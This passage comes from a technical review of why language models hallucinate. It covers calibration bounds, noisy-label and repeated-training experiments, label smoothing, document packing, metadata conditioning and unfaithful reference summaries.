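A model can avoid the errors only if δ is large, and ordinary training pushes δ down. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. They show that δ equals the rate at which this adjustment changes the cross-entropy loss when the factor is 1. If δ isn't zero, either slightly raising or slightly lowering the factor would reduce the loss, so any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should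 end up with a small δ.

In the example with 1,000 people, the model could give the 200 unseen people 1% of its probability instead of 20%. Its error rate would fall from about 20% to about 1%, but δ would rise to 0.19. The average loss would also increase by 0.43 nats, so training on the loss alone would undo the change.

However, a large δ does not guarantee fewer errors. If the model picked one date for each unseen person and always gave it, δ would be about 0.2, but 364 in 365 of those dates would still be wrong.

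A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but if the authors never wrote that phrase, its δ is 1, the largest possible value. A more useful model would give the 800 birthdays it has memorised and decline to give the other 200. It would never be wrong, and its δ would be 0.2, because the authors did state those 200 birthdays. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers some questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Kalai and Vempala had also warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable in general.

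"Miscalibration" (δ) here means how far the model's output departs from its training text, so a model can have a large δ even if every percentage it states is accurate. Kalai and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that models trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Later training could in principle produce such models, although Kalai's group argues that right-or-wrong grading works against it.

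Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations with simple models that predict each word from the few before it. The rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, which made the models more likely to repeat statements from that data. Miscalibration increased, and the rate of false statements fell by half in some cases. This agrees with the theory, but the models were far simpler than modern language models and the facts were artificial.

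Applying the bound to a real model is harder. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple counts from the training data could be used to estimate the hallucination rate if the model is well enough calibrated. But these must be counts of facts, and the same fact can appear in countless wordings. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring calibration over facts may be infeasible.

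### Novelty and memory

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid falsehoods just by giving up calibration. They kept Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions and looked at how often a model generates statements that are not in its training data. If one in 365 of these unseen statements is true and the model can't tell which, then on average 364 out of 365 of the new statements it generates will be false, whether it spreads its probability over many of them or concentrates it on a few. Under these assumptions, a model can be sure of avoiding falsehoods only if it never generates statements outside its training data.

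One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound gets weaker as the training data grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate the errors. Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the amount of data, as long as the model still produces new statements. But it assumes that unseen truths look just like unseen falsehoods, which fails wherever a model can reason its way to a new truth. In their experiment on about 2,350 customer reviews, novelty and error rose together, but an "error" there was a text that a judge did not accept as a review, rather than a false statement of fact.

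A model that only repeats facts from its training data still needs memory to distinguish them from other statements. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculated how much. In their setting, a model stores a set of random facts and later scores each statement by how likely it is to be in the set. Every statement outside the set counts as false, so there are no unseen truths to guess. When true facts are rare among plausible statements, a system that recognises every stored fact and wrongly accepts one in 1,000 false statements needs about 10 bits of memory per fact. Reducing that error rate to one in a million takes about 20 bits per fact.

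Guo and Li prove that a model with too little memory minimises cross-entropy loss by giving every true fact high confidence, most false statements none, and the remaining false statements the same confidence as the true ones. This gives a lower loss than forgetting some facts or becoming unsure of all of them. They found a tendency towards the same pattern of confidence in small models trained on random strings and in larger pretrained models fine-tuned on invented identifiers and real book numbers.

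This limits how much abstention can help. A model that declines to answer whenever its confidence is low will still assert the falsehoods it can't tell apart from facts. Raising the confidence threshold makes it reject facts as well. Giving the model more memory or letting it look facts up would help.

### Inevitable errors and negligible ones

Other proofs that hallucination is inevitable come from the theory of computation and don't depend on rare facts. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli published one in 2024, which Suzuki, He and colleagues restate and strengthen in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). Every language model is a computer program, and one can number all possible programs and all possible questions. One then defines the correct answer to question 1 as anything except what program 1 would output, the correct answer to question 2 as anything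 except what programs 1 and 2 would output, and so on. Program 50, for example, gets every question from number 50 onwards wrong, and every other program is likewise wrong on infinitely many questions.

No training method or amount of data can prevent these errors, because the argument constructs its "truth" so that every program gets some answers wrong. But it doesn't show how often a user would meet one of the errors. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. Infinitely many questions come after number 20, but together they account for only about one request in a million.

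Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of error can be made as small as one likes, given enough correct training data. Their proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer it has seen and returns an empty text for anything else. With enough data, it will have seen nearly every question that people are likely to ask. For an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, their formula requires more than 10^30 examples. They acknowledge that this number is enormous and attribute it to having assumed nothing about how language works. They aimed to show that when models make errors in practice, the errors come from the data or the training method, not from the limits of computation.

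They aren't quite right to set Kalai and Vempala's result aside as one about training data that differs from the real world. Kalai and Vempala draw the training data and later text from the same source, and facts are missing because the sample is finite. The results are still compatible, because as a sample from a fixed source grows, the share of unseen facts and Kalai and Vempala's bound both tend towards zero. How fast this happens matters in practice, and Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections a constant share of items appears exactly once, even as the collection grows. For the hospital letters the share never falls, because every new patient has an appointment that no earlier letter mentions.

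Another line of theory concerns a learner that sees an endless stream of examples from an unknown language and must generate new sentences that belong to it. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the learner to keep making mistakes forever, but at a limited rate. For some collections of possible languages, no learner can ever stop making mistakes, but one can succeed if it is allowed to err on a share of its outputs that shrinks toward zero. What a learner can achieve also depends on how much of the language it has to cover. Similarly, the model in the birthday example could avoid every error by talking only about the 800 people it had seen.

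## Experiments with wrong and random labels

The proofs leave open whether training on unpredictable targets makes a model more confident than it should be. Researchers can test this by replacing some or all of the answers in the training data with wrong or random ones, then comparing the resulting network with one trained on the original data. Most of the early experiments used image classifiers, which use the same cross-entropy loss as language models but choose from a short, fixed list of labels.

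### Image classifiers

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned to reproduce all the training labels, but it classified 9.8% of new images correctly, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, another network learned 95% of about a million random labels across 1,000 classes. The networks progressed slowly at first but began to fit the labels after several passes through the data, because each image kept the same label on every pass.

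In apparent contrast, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that networks could classify images accurately even when most of their training labels were wrong. For each correctly labelled image, they added as many as 100 randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, only about 11% of the labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were correct, yet the best network recognised 91% of the test digits. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network reached 85% on CIFAR-10. Networks also learned when some wrong labels were more common than others, as long as the correct label was still slightly more common than any of them. Noisier training sets required more correct labels. To reach 90% on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty.

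Rolnick and colleagues made noisy examples by repeating each image with random labels. A picture of a seven appeared once with the label "7" and 100 more times with labels drawn at random, so there was no single label to memorise. A network would minimise its loss by giving the right digit a probability of 11/101, or 10.9%, and each of the others 9.9%. It would then choose the right digit every time while giving it a probability of only 11%. The experiment measured accuracy but not confidence, so this probability is calculated rather than observed.

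Reusing images can't be the whole explanation. In a check with 2,500 clean digits, Rolnick and colleagues took the noisy examples from other images, so that a network could have memorised their labels, and the results were essentially the same. The length of training probably matters too, since networks tend to learn what many examples share before they memorise the exceptions. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) followed this process in 89 training runs on the handwritten digits. It measured how much a network's predictions revealed about the particular wrong labels it had received, beyond what the true digit would reveal. This amount rose on the training images as the network memorised their labels. It stayed near zero on new images with freshly drawn wrong labels, which the network could not predict from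 anything it had memorised.

They also tried giving every training image a wrong label. Accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Each wrong label still carried information because it ruled out one digit, and the network had learned to avoid the right answer. Labels that are always wrong are therefore a poor stand-in for undetermined targets, which carry no information about the individual case.

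### Seen once or memorised

The hospital letters can produce both outcomes. Suppose patients must take a certain drug with food, and the record names the drug. The clerk writes "with food" in 80% of the letters about it and mistakenly writes "on an empty stomach" in the rest. The model first sees each letter once. If it gives "with food" a probability of q, then in every 100 letters the 80 correct ones raise that phrase's score by 80 × (1 − q) and the 20 wrong ones lower it by 20 × q. These cancel when q is 0.8. Greedy decoding then gives every patient the right instruction, although the model assigns it a probability of only 0.8. The model is underconfident because it has learned how often the clerk writes the phrase, which is less often than the phrase is true.

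Suppose the developers train on the same letters many times, and the model has enough capacity to distinguish the patients. Mr Okafor's letter contains the mistake, so each pass over it raises the probability of "on an empty stomach", and no other letter about him lowers it. Say the phrase starts at a probability of 0.2, and each pass raises its score, relative to the correct phrase, by one minus its current probability. The probability reaches 0.51 after two passes, 0.89 after ten and 0.99 after 100.

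The effect on the model's output for new patients depends on how the model generalises. The table is based on the assumption that a model that has memorised its training letters copies the most similar one, with the confidence it learned for that letter.

| Training | Detail | Probability the model gives its answer | Right for new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each letter once | Food instruction | 0.80 | 100% (greedy decoding) |
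| Each letter once | Month of next visit | 0.083 | 8% |
| Memorised | Food instruction | close to 1 | 80% |
| Memorised | Month of next visit | close to 1 | 8% |

Memorising the letters makes the model less accurate on the food instruction. It can't make the model less accurate on the month, but it raises the model's confidence in its answer from a justified one in twelve to near certainty.

Some real networks behave like the copying model. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, labelled 30% of the cats as objects, and trained a network until it reproduced every training label. The network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects and made few extra mistakes on other animals, even though the labels did not identify which animals were cats. A network that had learned the most probable label would have classified every cat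 as an animal. Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of this result for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, and conjecture that it holds much more widely. They recorded which labels the networks chose but not the probabilities the networks gave each label.

Guo and colleagues measured probabilities, though with ordinary labels. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, their 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while an older five-layer design was close to calibrated. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident about them. Late in training, the 110-layer network's error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy loss on those images rose. Deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, as were those trained with less weight decay, a penalty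 that keeps the weights small. Guo and colleagues don't claim that these features cause overconfidence, but the pattern fits the memorisation account.

### Label smoothing

One old remedy changes the targets themselves. Label smoothing takes a small share α of the probability away from the label and spreads it evenly over all the classes:

smoothed target = (1 − α) × original target + α ÷ number of classes

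With label smoothing at α = 0.1 and twelve possible months, the month in the letter has a target probability of 0.908 and each of the others has 0.008. The loss on a memorised letter is now lowest when the model gives that month 0.908, so further passes no longer push the probability towards 1. Smoothing doesn't change what the model learns from letters seen once, because the smoothed targets still average one-twelfth for each month. The drawback is that smoothing applies equally to every target, so the model would learn to give the correct month only 0.908 even if the record stated it.

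Results with noisy labels are mixed. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) reports that Lukasik and colleagues (2020) found that label smoothing counteracts wrong labels, while Wei and colleagues (2021) found that it spreads the probabilities too far under heavy noise. For language models, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that calibration got markedly worse after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests with example replies). Smoothing helped preserve calibration, but much less in some settings, which they connect to the size of the model's internal layers and vocabulary.

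### Repeated passes in language models

The clearest comparison for language models uses artificial text whose unpredictability is known exactly. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) generated sequences from a vocabulary of 1,024 made-up tokens, with each token depending only on the one before. In the noisiest version, all the tokens were almost equally likely, and predicting with the exact probabilities would give an average loss of 6.81 nats. A model trained on 140 million tokens of this text, with almost no repetition, reached a loss of 6.88 on new sequences. When the same model was instead trained on two million tokens repeated about 65 times, its loss was 0.83 on the training sequences and 12.47 on new ones.

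Giving all 1,024 tokens the same probability would have produced a loss of 6.93. A loss of 12.47 is only possible if the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and is usually wrong. It corresponds to a probability of about four in a million for the correct next token, when the best achievable was about one in a thousand. The harm came from repeated training on the nearly random targets, since the model trained on them only once stayed close to the ideal. It also extended to sequences outside the training data.

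The effect was milder on ordinary text. On 7.4 million tokens of Korean web pages, the loss on new text was lowest after about four passes, at 4.9 nats, and had risen to 7.4 after 22. Shin and Kim then replaced 15% of the tokens in the context with random ones, leaving the targets unchanged. This removed about a third of the rise on the web pages and about 60% on the noisiest artificial text. But the model trained with altered contexts reproduced more of that artificial text word for word, with the share of 50-token passages rising from 40% to 56%. A model can therefore memorize more of its training data while being less overconfident about new data, at least in models of this size (at most 336 million weights).

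Fine-tuning datasets are small, so developers often train on them several times. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models whose accuracy on test questions stayed stable while their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose quickly. The models also became less well calibrated, and their answers became less varied. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss these changes. Guo and colleagues had already seen image classifiers' loss rise while their accuracy held steady.

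*TRAP* (2026), a privacy study, comes closest to the hospital letters. Some of its fine-tuning examples contain a dossier about an applicant and ask for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that isn't in the dossier, so the model can only memorise it. In other examples, the answer follows from the dossier by a rule that is either easy or too hard for the model to learn. When the rule was easy, the model had memorised almost nothing by the time its loss on held-out examples was lowest. When the model couldn't learn the rule, that loss reached its lowest point within a few passes, before most of the memorisation had happened. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss would therefore avoid much of the memorisation.

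### Wrong labels in language models

If models learn the true spread of noisy labels, their confidence should fall as the noise increases. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports this for a text classifier. With clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels corrupted, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below. At 10% noise the expected calibration error was 6.4%, about the same as the 7.0% with clean labels, so that measure alone would not have shown the change from overconfidence to underconfidence. The experiment ran each noisy condition only once. The training software also adjusted the classifier's final probabilities using a sample with the same corrupted labels, which could account for some of the drop in confidence.

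Wrong labels sometimes reduce accuracy more than they did for Rolnick and colleagues. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped the labels on positive and negative reviews. With 40% flipped, accuracy fell from 94% to 85% for Llama-2-7B, from 91% to 76% for the much smaller GPT-2, and from 94% to 58% for Qwen2-0.5B. Spelling mistakes in the reviews made hardly any difference. A model that had learned how often labels were flipped would give the correct label a probability of 60% and would lose no accuracy if it chose the likelier label. One that copied memorised labels would be right about 60% of the time. Qwen2-0.5B's 58% is close to that, but accuracy figures can't show whether copying was the reason.

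Noise can also do damage in a single pass. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) fine-tuned two models for one pass over a set of questions on which both already scored over 80%. When a small number of the training answers were wrong, performance collapsed under cross-entropy but held up under a loss equal to minus the target's probability. If p is the target's probability, cross-entropy pushes the target's score up by 1 − p, while the other loss pushes it up by p × (1 − p). For a wrong answer to which the model assigns 1% probability, the pushes are 0.99 and 0.0099, so labels that contradict what the model has already learned have little effect under the second loss.

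With this protection, the model's probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty, because the second loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the most likely answer. Methods that drop high-loss tokens as likely errors have a related problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Error Norm Truncation* that a target can also have a low probability because many continuations are possible.

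### Dice, coins and names

Another way to test a model's probabilities is to ask it for a random choice whose true distribution is known. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions, with a separate request for each draw. Ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the other passed on one. For a coin that should come up 1 in 70% of tosses, seven models were off by about 30 percentage points, as they would be if they had answered 1 nearly every time. The bias also appeared in practical tasks. When told to spread the correct answers of multiple-choice questions evenly over four positions, GPT-OSS-120B put 55% at C and under 5% at A.

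Describing the right probabilities in the prompt can move a model's probabilities further from them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined the scores a model gave to two options that it should have chosen in a 70:30 ratio. For that split, the scores should differ by 0.85. They differed by 6.5 (odds of about 665 to 1) when the prompt didn't describe the target distribution, and by 14.75 (about 2.5 million to 1) when it did. Asked 200 times to flip a fair coin, a model answered heads 85% of the time.

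Training after pretraining seems to cause much of this. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained to be helpful assistants are worse at producing random numbers than the pretrained models they came from, and that the collapse onto one answer grows at every stage. But pretrained models don't produce random numbers reliably either. GPT-2, which had only pretraining, gave very uneven probabilities to the numbers after a sentence about rolling a 20-sided die. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the numbers people write after such a sentence, and those need not be evenly spread.

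Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, who reported the GPT-2 result, tried training models on deliberately random targets. For each prompt they listed a set of valid answers y and minimised the cross-entropy against all the answers in the set at once, weighting each by its desired probability p*:

loss = − sum over y of p*(y) × log p(y)

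For a random number from one to ten, each answer has a weight of 0.1, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each number a probability of 0.1. Before this training, Gemma and Llama-2 each answered "five" more than 60% of the time. Training raised the entropy of the three models' answers from between 1.07 and 1.88 nats to between 2.28 and 2.30 nats, where the maximum for ten numbers is 2.30.

For first names, they trained models on a sample of 200 from US birth records. After training, 1,000 answers contained between 442 and 490 different names, up from between 129 and 225, and most of the answers were not among the 200 training names. Training on five of six tasks, which included picking fruits, African countries and dates in June, also made answers to the sixth more varied.

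These models trained on many valid answers to the same prompt at once, so they had no single answer to memorise. Ordinary text, however, has only one target for each context. In other experiments in *Sample What You Say*, models trained on single sampled answers also became better at sampling, including from types of distribution absent from their training. Random targets can therefore make a model's probabilities more accurate, as long as training does not tie each prompt to one arbitrary answer.

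None of these tests gave the model a way to decline. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to choose one of ten classes, and Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues told their model to output only a name. Such experiments can show that training moved a probability from one-twelfth to nearly 1, or back again, but they can't show whether a model that gives a month a probability of one-twelfth would state that month or admit that it doesn't know. Someone asking for a random name wants a wider spread of names, but the same spread in answer to a question about Mrs Hale's appointment would produce a different made-up month each time.

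Farquhar and colleagues' test samples several answers and checks whether they agree. It would flag a model that spreads its probability over twelve months, but it could miss one that had learned from repeated passes over the training data to be nearly certain, because that model might give the same wrong month in every sample.

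## Training texts separated from the information that supports them

Ordinary training text unintentionally includes targets that the context cannot determine, often because developers cut documents into fixed-length pieces. Ding and colleagues trained language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on documents divided in two ways to test whether these cuts make models less faithful to their context.

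### What a cut removes

When developers join documents and cut them into equal pieces, often of 2,048 tokens, a model can't look back past the start of a piece. Ding and colleagues describe a Python program that loads its settings into a variable called "config" and uses that variable a few lines later. If the cut falls between the two lines, the second piece uses "config" without defining it. Cuts can also keep a model from learning a fact it could otherwise have memorised. If one piece names a conference and the next gives its venue as Vienna, the model can't connect the two.

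The same problem could affect the hospital letters. If a cut separates a patient's record from the letter, the context no longer determines the drug names, although they could have been copied from the record in the uncut document. Ding and colleagues suspect that a model trained on many such pieces learns to rely less on its context, and so makes up details even when the context contains the right ones.

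They illustrate this with an artificial process that produces only zeros and ones. The first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later token repeats the first with probability p and otherwise takes the other value. Model A trains on whole sequences. Model B trains on the first token alone and on the remaining tokens as a separate sequence, so the first token is never followed by anything in its training data. Both have unlimited data and fit it perfectly.

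Suppose p is 0.9, and both models receive a new sequence that starts with 0.

1. Model A gives the next token a probability of 0.9 of being 0, which is correct.
2. Model B treats the 0 as one of the later tokens, which match a hidden first token only 90% of the time. It therefore gives the next token a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of being 0.
3. If the second token turns out to be 1, model B treats the two tokens as equally good evidence and gives even odds for the third. The correct probability of 0 is still 0.9.

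On the second token, model B's expected loss is 0.350 nats, compared with 0.325 for model A. The gap eventually closes as the sequence gets longer, because the later tokens reveal the first one. It closes faster when p is high. By analogy, a cut does little lasting damage if the text soon repeats the missing information.

Model B's probabilities are exactly right for the cut sequences it trained on, but they are too spread out for whole sequences. If it samples the second token of a whole sequence, it therefore writes the less likely value 18% of the time instead of 10%.

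The process exaggerates the problem in one respect, because real training data also includes plenty of uncut documents. A model that could always recognise an incomplete context would copy the drug names when it had the record and guess only when it didn't, and cross-entropy would reward it for both. Cuts do harm only if the model can't reliably tell the two situations apart. For example, a slice from the middle of an article may look like the start of a short one. Experiments are needed to determine whether this matters in practice.

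### Best-fit Packing

Ding and colleagues' alternative, Best-fit Packing, cuts a document only if it is longer than a whole training sequence. It then sorts the pieces and uncut documents from longest to shortest and puts each one into the fullest sequence that still has room for it.

Their illustration uses sequences of 8 tokens and five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Joining the documents and slicing the result every 8 tokens cuts the first three documents. Best-fit Packing cuts only the first, which is too long for one sequence, into pieces of 8 and 6 tokens. The 8-token piece and the 7-token document each get their own sequence, the 6-token piece shares one with the 2-token document, and the 5-token and 3-token documents share another. Both methods need four sequences.

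Real collections pack almost as neatly because most documents are short. For about a billion web pages and sequences of 2,048 tokens, the method produced only 0.0024% more sequences than slicing. Packing took about three hours on a single processor thread.

Ding and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, with sequences of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. They also trained 7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of code. The table compares the two methods at a sequence length of 2,048 tokens.

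| Measure | Joined and sliced | Best-fit Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with an undefined name, HumanEval (lower is better) | 5.10% | 2.41% |
| Programs with an undefined name, MBPP (lower is better) | 9.52% | 3.97% |
| Answers that follow an altered passage, NQ-Swap | 45.62% | 51.03% |
| Instructions followed against a memorised phrase, MemoTrap | 35.58% | 41.56% |
| Trivia questions answered from memory, TriviaQA | 57.01% | 57.20% |
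| XSum summaries with no detected fabrication | 86.20% | 85.57% |

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of programming problems. The researchers used a code-analysis program to find undefined names, so these figures don't depend on anyone's judgement. They are also the best evidence that models reproduce the flaws that cutting introduces into their training text. The sliced code contained many names without definitions, and the models trained on it wrote such names about twice as often.

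NQ-Swap replaces the true answer in a passage with a different name, so a model answers correctly only if it uses the passage instead of its memory. Packing improved results on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, including at the longer sequence length. This fits the idea that cutting documents trains a model to neglect its context.

Recall from memory hardly changed at 2,048 tokens. Ding and colleagues suggest that common facts appear in many documents, so a model can still learn a fact from another copy when one is cut. Rare facts may have no other copy. Consistent with this, packing raised accuracy from 43.9% to 46.7% on a set of hard science questions but made almost no difference on an easier set about better-known facts.

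The XSum figures come from an automatic detector that compared each one-sentence summary with its news article. Packing made no significant difference to them at either sequence length. On longer news summaries, two automatic measures of faithfulness improved at 2,048 tokens, but only one improved significantly at 8,192.

### What else packing changes

Besides removing undetermined targets with Best-fit Packing, Ding and colleagues blocked the model from attending to (drawing information from) unrelated documents earlier in the same sequence. Ordinary slicing had no such block. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained another text model on sliced documents with the block. Average performance on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap was 40.6% with ordinary slicing, 42.4% with slicing and the block, and 46.3% with packing and the block, so the block accounts for about a third of the improvement.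 They didn't run this comparison for code, so some of the fall in undefined names may also come from the block.

The last two text models had the same perplexity on new text, 9.53, although one followed its context noticeably better. A developer comparing only their average loss would have had no reason to prefer packing.

Even with the block in place, packed sequences differ from sliced ones in several ways. Whole documents give a model more practice at using information from far back in the context, which could help even if guessing at details separated from their supporting text did no harm. Packing also improved behaviour that has little to do with missing facts. When asked for a three-sentence summary, the model trained on sliced text wrote 4.9 sentences on average, while the model trained on packed text wrote 3.1.

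A cleaner test would compare two sets of training data with the same number of cuts and pieces of equal length. The cuts in one set would separate details from the sentences that support them, while those in the other would fall where the later text doesn't depend on the earlier text. Alternatively, both training runs could use identical pieces, with only the details that lost their support excluded from the loss in one run.

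### Later work on packing

*Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing*, by Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025), compares several ways of dividing text for further training an existing model on news, finance or medicine. Best-fit Packing gave lower perplexity than slicing for all three main models and all three subjects. But after fine-tuning on eight classification tasks, each model did slightly worse with packing on two to four of them. The model outputs a label in these tasks, so the results reveal little about whether it makes up details.

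A small demonstration in the same paper bears more directly on the question. Yin and colleagues added an invented announcement of a bioengineering forum to a collection of news articles and trained on sequences of just 32 tokens. They then asked each model to continue a sentence that named the forum and ended with "will be held on". After training with Best-fit Packing, which splits documents longer than the sequence, none of five completions had the right date and two had the right place. After training with a method that lets consecutive pieces overlap, three of five had the right date and all had the right place. Five completions are very few, and the overlap repeats some of the text, which may have helped the second model. Still, the wrong dates are what one would expect if the first model learned how such announcements read without learning this one's details.

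Which documents share a training sequence also matters. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further on Wikipedia articles, with one to ten related articles in each sequence. After fine-tuning, the models had to write out the relevant articles from memory before answering a question. Sometimes a model recalled the right title but gave the wrong text. On one set of questions, Gemma 2 2B made this error 15.5% of the time after training with one article per sequence, 11.1% with two and 47.4% with ten. On a second set, it made this error less often with ten articles per sequence than with one.

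Most of the gain in answer accuracy disappeared when Prato and colleagues blocked attention between the articles in a sequence, whereas Ding and colleagues found that blocking such attention helped. The results probably differ because Prato's group chose articles on related subjects, while ordinary slicing puts arbitrary documents next to each other.

Gemma's false recalls rose from 11.1% when the groups of articles changed on every pass to 32.9% when the same two articles stayed together in the same order throughout training. Prato and colleagues suggest that the model then has trouble recalling an article without the one it was paired with. If so, extra context during training can also lead to false statements, because the model learns to depend on information it won't have later.

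Developers have adopted best-fit packing. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with it in sequences of 8,192 tokens. The report gives reduced hallucination as one reason for this choice, and attributes the reduction to less misleading context from other documents. Ding and colleagues found that reducing such context accounted for the smaller part of the improvement in context following.

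### Telling the model where a text came from

Adding some of the missing information to the context can also make targets less undetermined. The statement that the school year begins in September is true in the United States but not in Australia, and the author may have left out the country because local readers knew it. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with each article's web address, country and continent placed before its text. They trained other models on the same articles without these labels, keeping the design and the number of training tokens the same.

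The researchers tested the models on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. Models trained with and without labels both received the country in the prompt. The researchers measured how often a model's preference among the listed answers moved in the right direction when the country changed. Training with labels raised this from 6.0% to 7.8% of question pairs for models with 1 billion weights, and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion.

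This is a cleaner test than packing because the articles stay the same. The gains are small, however. The models also only chose between listed answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would make up fewer details in their own writing.

The date of a text can help in the same way, since many facts change over time. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found that models given the date of each training text memorised facts from the training period better and made better-calibrated predictions about later facts.

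Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, added only the name of the website to training texts. Their model with 1.6 billion weights matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more data. But when they labelled every training text and tested the model without labels, it answered 28.8% of a set of hard science questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model. They therefore leave out the labels for the last tenth of training.

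*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, a 2025 study using artificial languages, found that models trained with metadata labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. They caught up when the prompts were longer. A model that always receives a text's source in training gets less practice at inferring it from a few words.

According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), detailed labels speed up pretraining, but broad categories make no noticeable difference. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model trained with each text preceded by its type, language, subject area and source, to reduce uncertainty about what follows. None of these labels would contain Mrs Hale's appointment, though. A source label can narrow down what kind of author wrote a text, but it leaves out most of what that author had looked up.

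### Reference answers that say more than their inputs

Some training examples never contained the supporting information. Datasets for summarisation and dialogue pair an input with a reference, the answer a model should learn to give. People write many of these references using knowledge that the input lacks, as the Boston doctors did in their discharge summaries.

XSum, the news dataset in Ding and colleagues' tests, is a well-known case. It pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, which are the sentences journalists wrote to introduce them. These sentences often include a first name, a place or a date that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators examine the summaries of 500 articles. In 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, all three marked at least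 one word in common as unsupported by the article or as misrepresenting it.

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) audited three collections of conversations. The people who wrote the replies had a short passage of information to use, but many added opinions, experiences or facts of their own. Two linguists judged 200 replies from each collection and 200 from each of three models trained on that collection.

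| Dataset | References with unsupported content | Model outputs with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | 76.9% | 73.1% to 79.3% (four models) |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | GPT-2 81.2%, DoHA 68.5%, CTRL 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | GPT-2 81.5%, DoHA 72.5%, CTRL 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | GPT-2 79.0%, DoHA 78.0%, CTRL 65.2% |

On XSum, the models' summaries went beyond or misrepresented the article about as often as the journalists' did. The models added outside information somewhat less often (63% to 72% of summaries, against 73%) but misrepresented information from the article more than twice as often (17% to 20%, against 7%). Imitating the journalists' summaries can't explain the models' higher rate of misrepresentation.

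The models' added details were also much less likely to be true than the journalists', which Maynez and colleagues presumed accurate and didn't check. Of the best model's summaries, 73.1% contained unsupported material, but only 7.8% contained unsupported material that all three annotators confirmed as true. Another model, summarising an article about the politician Zac Goldsmith, called him "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who doesn't exist. It also correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016, though the article doesn't give the year. The model had probably memorised it in pretraining.

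In the dialogue data, most models produced unsupported content more often than the references did. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0% of GPT-2's replies had no support at all, compared with 19.7% of the references. A model that had learned the reference writers' habits perfectly and sampled from all its probabilities would match their rate. Dziri and colleagues instead sampled each token from only the most probable options that together made up 60% of the probability. This can make a common habit nearly universal, much as greedy decoding does, but they did not test whether it caused the increase. GPT-2 may also have been poor at using the passage.

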